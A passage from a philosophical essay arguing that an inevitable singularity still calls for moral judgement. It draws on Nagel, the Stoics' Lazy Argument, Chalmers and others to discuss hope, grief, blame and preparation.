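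But James, in *Pragmatism*, then applies his test to whether God or blind matter runs the world. If the world ended this instant, he says, the dispute would be idle, because both sides would be explaining the same history. Our world has a future, though. Scientists of his day predicted that the sun would dim and that everything people cared about would perish, while believers expected God to preserve what mattered. James counts the resulting difference in "attitudes of hope and expectation" as practical. Nobody can choose whether God exists, so by his standard a question can be practical even if nobody can affect the answer.

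This only partly answers the mootness argument, because James's believer and materialist expect different things to happen. If two people both expected a superintelligence to spend a million years in contemplation, and disagreed only about whether that was worth doing, a strict follower of James could still call their dispute idle.

Friedrich Nietzsche proposed another response to what cannot be changed, *amor fati*, or the love of fate. In *The Gay Science* (1882), he resolved to learn to see what is necessary in things as beautiful. In *Ecce Homo*, written in 1888, he said that human greatness means wanting nothing to be different, and loving what is necessary instead of merely bearing it. Sutton's suggestion that people be proud of their successors is somewhat similar.

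Nietzsche's answer does not support the mootness argument, because he approves of what must happen instead of suspending judgement about it. But a person who loved the singularity only because it was necessary would have to love it even if it tortured everybody. Nietzsche might accept this, since he valued such love as a sign of a person's strength. In that case, loving the singularity is a way of living with it and gives no reason to think it good.

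### What "ought implies can" leaves open

Under the principle "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Kant, nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A lifeguard whom someone else has chained to a pier has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. Similarly, nobody has a duty to prevent the singularity if nobody can.

The child's death is just as bad, though. The principle limits what people have to do, but implies nothing about how good or bad the outcome is. We would think something was wrong with a lifeguard who watched calmly because the chain had relieved him of his duty.

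We would also judge him differently if he had chained himself up for a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates Aristotle's view with a drunk driver who runs a stop sign and is responsible for the harm because he chose to drink. Aristotle compared people who can no longer change their bad characters to a patient who became incurable by ignoring his doctor. So if the singularity became unavoidable only because of what certain people built, their inability to stop it now would be a poor excuse. If it had been unavoidable all along, they couldn't be blamed for making it so, but they might still have made it come sooner.

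### The comparison with death

Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether death is bad for the person who dies, even though everybody dies. If the mootness argument were sound, death's inevitability would make that debate pointless.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought death was not bad. *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a textbook chapter, sets out an argument of this kind, which says that you stop being conscious when you die, so being dead is not bad for you and you should not fear it. Dying may hurt, but that is a separate matter. The Roman poet Lucretius added that nobody is troubled by the ages before they were born, so nobody should be troubled by the time after their death.

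Thomas Nagel replied in a 1970 essay that death is bad because of what it takes away. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the essay, he answered Lucretius by arguing that death, unlike not existing before birth, deprives people of time they would otherwise have enjoyed. Nagel also argued that a misfortune need not feel like one. He imagined a brain injury that reduces an intelligent man to the condition of a contented infant. The man is happy as long as somebody feeds him and keeps him dry, but most people would think something terrible had happened to him.

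Nagel imagined that everyone was bound to die after six months of agony. He asked whether inevitability would make this any less unpleasant, and why a loss should be different from a pain in this respect.

The answer affects how people live. Epicurus thought that people had to give up their fear of death to be happy, as Scott (2021) explains in *The Philosophy of Death*. If Nagel is right, people have good reason to mourn the dead and to put off dying. If Epicurus is right, neither dying of old age nor being killed painlessly by a superintelligence is bad for those who die, so the main benefit and the main risk in Bostrom's calculations would both disappear. If a superintelligence made everyone as contented as Nagel's brain-injured man, Nagel would call it a catastrophe, while an Epicurean might find little wrong with it.

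Judging death may still guide people's choices, since they can at least postpone it, but we also judge things that we can't affect at all. Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes up with no memory of the day before. The nurse isn't sure whether this is the patient who had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or the one who will have one hour of it later today. The patient can't change which is true, but most people would hope they had already had the ten hours, because the pain would be over. In a passage that the article *Death* (2013) quotes, Nagel later explained our different attitudes to the time before birth and the time after death similarly, as an example of a more general asymmetry between past and future.

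### What judgement is for besides choosing

People don't hope or grieve only to achieve something. A defender of the mootness argument might say the patient's hope is pointless because it won't change anything. But a widow's grief won't bring her husband back either, and it is still fitting because she has lost something of great value. In the same way, people have to judge an unavoidable singularity before they can tell whether hope, dread or grief would be fitting.

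People also have to judge the singularity to prepare for it. Suppose some islanders learn that a foreign fleet will land next spring and that they can't keep it away. They should plant extra crops and learn the language if the sailors are coming to trade, but hide the grain and move the children inland if the sailors are coming to raid. People who expected a singularity might similarly have to decide whether to save for old age, what to teach their children, or which projects to finish first. Most of these decisions depend only on how the machines will treat people.

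A defender could reply that preparing involves choices, so judgement still has a point, but only because it guides those choices. That is reasonable, but it changes the argument. If the first premise covers every kind of choice, the second must be that no choice depends on whether the singularity will be good, which doesn't follow from the fact that the singularity is coming.

Finally, even if the singularity is inevitable, people need to judge it to know whom to thank or blame. Suppose a company's work brings the singularity forward from 2036 to 2035. If the singularity is bad, the company has taken a year of ordinary life from some eight billion people. If it is good and ends ageing, the company has saved many of the roughly 62 million people who would have died during that year.

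The company might say that it only went along with what was bound to happen. Chrysippus, the most important early Stoic, rejected this excuse, although he believed that fate determined everything. According to the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae*, he had no patience with wrongdoers who took refuge in fate "as if in the asylum of some shrine." Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, explains Chrysippus's reasoning. A push starts a stone cylinder moving down a slope, but it keeps rolling because of its shape. A square block might not have rolled. Events push people in the same way, and what they do next depends on their characters.

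One objection is that people did not choose what formed their characters, just as a cylinder did not choose its shape. Hildebrandt answers for Chrysippus that most people would not excuse someone for eating a slice of chocolate cake just because their parents had taught them to love chocolate. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer is enough. But the company's excuse is weaker than the one Chrysippus rejected, because the argument from competition implies only that somebody would have built a superintelligence, not that this company had to.

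### The Lazy Argument

In *On Fate*, Cicero records an argument that ancient critics of the Stoics made, much like the one about mootness (the Logic Museum website has the Latin and an English translation). Either you are fated to recover from an illness or you are fated not to. In both cases the outcome will be the same whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the Lazy Argument, because anyone who followed it consistently would never do anything. Cicero observes that it works just as well without fate, if we suppose only that "You will recover" has always been true or always been false.

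Chrysippus replied by distinguishing simple outcomes from conjoined ones. A simple outcome, such as a person's eventual death, will happen whatever anyone does. A conjoined outcome happens only together with something else. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. If you are going to recover because a doctor treats you, you are fated to call the doctor as well as to recover. It can still be true that you would have died without treatment. The mistake in the Lazy Argument is to infer "You will recover whatever you do" from "You will recover."

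Hildebrandt points out that the doctor differs from Milo's opponent, because some patients get well on their own. So Chrysippus must have meant that a fated event is conjoined with whatever actually brings it about, not only with things it could never happen without.

Carneades, a sceptic who argued against the Stoics, thought the Lazy Argument was carelessly reasoned, so he attacked fate differently. He argued that if earlier causes determine everything, nothing is in our power, but that some things are. Even if he was right that determinism would leave nothing in our power, that would not support the mootness argument in particular, because it would be just as much a reason to give up every other decision, such as what to eat.

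Most arguments for inevitability describe a conjoined outcome, one that comes about only through what people do. They predict a singularity because competitors will keep building better machines, and it would not happen if everyone stopped. An engineer who says "It is coming anyway, so my work makes no difference" makes the same mistake as a patient who says "I will recover anyway, so the doctor makes no difference." One engineer's contribution may well be tiny, but that would need a separate argument.

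We have granted something stronger, that the singularity is a simple outcome and will come whatever anyone does. Even so, much about it could depend on what people do. Cicero's example of a simple outcome is that Socrates will die on a certain day. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* calls this example "quite inapt", because when Socrates dies depends on how he acts. He was certain to die, but he could have died in battle as a young man or escaped from prison instead of drinking the hemlock.

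### Whether it happens and which one happens

Chalmers says that if a singularity is inevitable, people should try to maximise the expected value of the world that follows. They would still have to judge outcomes, because nobody can maximise value without some idea of which outcomes are better. He thinks people can make at least a few crude comparisons, such as that ending disease and poverty would be good and destroying all sentient life would be bad.

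Chalmers also compares two ways of reaching superintelligence. People might extend or copy human brains, and the resulting minds would probably start with human values. These would include human faults, but they are "imperfections that we understand well." Or people might design minds from scratch and try to choose their values. If we value scientific progress, he suggests, we should build systems that value it too, since they will tend to build successors that do. He warns that competition may lead developers to ignore such constraints. If it always did, people would have no real choice between kinds of singularity, which is also a problem for Vinge's hope that people can set the initial conditions.

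Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a similar point about handing important decisions to AI. He expects AI systems to become so much more capable than humans that, "with reasonable likelihood", people can influence only what kind of handoff occurs. He adds that someone who thinks any handoff would be a mistake could still prefer that an unavoidable one go to machines that reflect on morality. Even a gradual handoff would involve definite decisions, such as whether to give AI systems control of the legal system.

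Judging a singularity can even become more important if it is inevitable. Suppose a year's work on a superintelligence's values would improve the outcome by 20 points if a singularity happened and make no difference otherwise. The work would then improve the outcome by an average of 2 points if the chance of a singularity were 10%, and by 20 points if it were certain. Similarly, a family has more reason to start comparing schools abroad if it is certain to move there than if it only might.

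Even people who couldn't rank possible superintelligences by their purposes could still prefer one that left the Earth to humans over one that didn't.

### When there is nothing to choose and no way to judge

The mootness argument is most convincing if the event is unavoidable, nobody can influence its form, and nobody can assess its purposes. An example would be an alien superintelligence that is on its way to Earth and will take control in ten years. Nothing people did would stop or change it, and its purposes would be beyond human moral knowledge.

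Humans who cannot judge the Singularity's purposes have no better grounds for hoping those purposes are good than for dreading that they are bad. Neither feeling need be a mistake, because a person can hope for or fear something merely because it is possible. Confidence either way would be a mistake, which a person can avoid by suspending judgement. Someone who loved the Singularity as Nietzsche loved fate, or who despaired of it, would have no evidence that it deserved that response.

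People might still know what the superintelligence would do to them. If they knew it would empty their cities and end their traditions, they could fittingly grieve for those things even if something splendid replaced them. Emigrants often cry at the airport without thinking they are wrong to leave. Without this knowledge, people would have no particular loss to grieve for.

When evidence can't settle whether the Singularity will be good, people can still compare attitudes toward it by their effects. Someone who loses a fifth of each of the ten remaining years to dread loses the equivalent of two years and gains nothing. That is a good practical reason for the calm that Epictetus recommends, but it has no bearing on whether the Singularity will turn out well.

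In this situation the mootness argument is largely right, because debating the newcomer's purposes would not change what it did or help anyone decide how to feel about them. But the debate would be pointless mainly because nobody could settle it, not because an answer would be useless. If someone trustworthy offered to reveal whether the purposes were good, most people would want to know, just as a passenger on a long flight wants to hear how a sister's surgery went.

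The argument is much weaker if any of the three conditions fails. If people could assess the purposes, they would know whether to spend the ten years celebrating or mourning, even though they could do nothing to change them. If they could influence the newcomer's form, they could try to secure decent treatment for humans without understanding its purposes any better. And if they could keep it away, they would have to decide whether to let it come, and would have strong reason to keep trying to understand it.

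People are also unlikely to be certain that they can do nothing. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a singularity is unavoidable and, if it is, 90% sure that nobody can influence its form. That leaves a 19% chance that people can still make a difference. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle who wrote around 200 AD, argued that in this sort of case it is safer not to believe in fate. If everything is fated, people who believe they have choices are wrong only in words, because they will do what they were always going to do. But if they do have choices and wrongly believe in fate, they may become lazy and leave important things undone. Hildebrandt thinks this argument is better than Alexander's other objections to the Stoics.

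People who spent years trying in vain to improve the singularity could have done something else with that time. Suppose an attempt takes effort worth 1 point and, if people can make a difference, has a one in ten chance of gaining 100 points. With a 19% chance that they can, the attempt gains 1.9 points on average, which is more than the effort it takes, so it is worth making. But the Stoics could say that believing in fate makes people happier, because they learn to want only what happens. If trying also means losing that peace of mind, and that loss is worth another point, the total loss is 2 points, and a person who cared only about these figures would do slightly better not to try.
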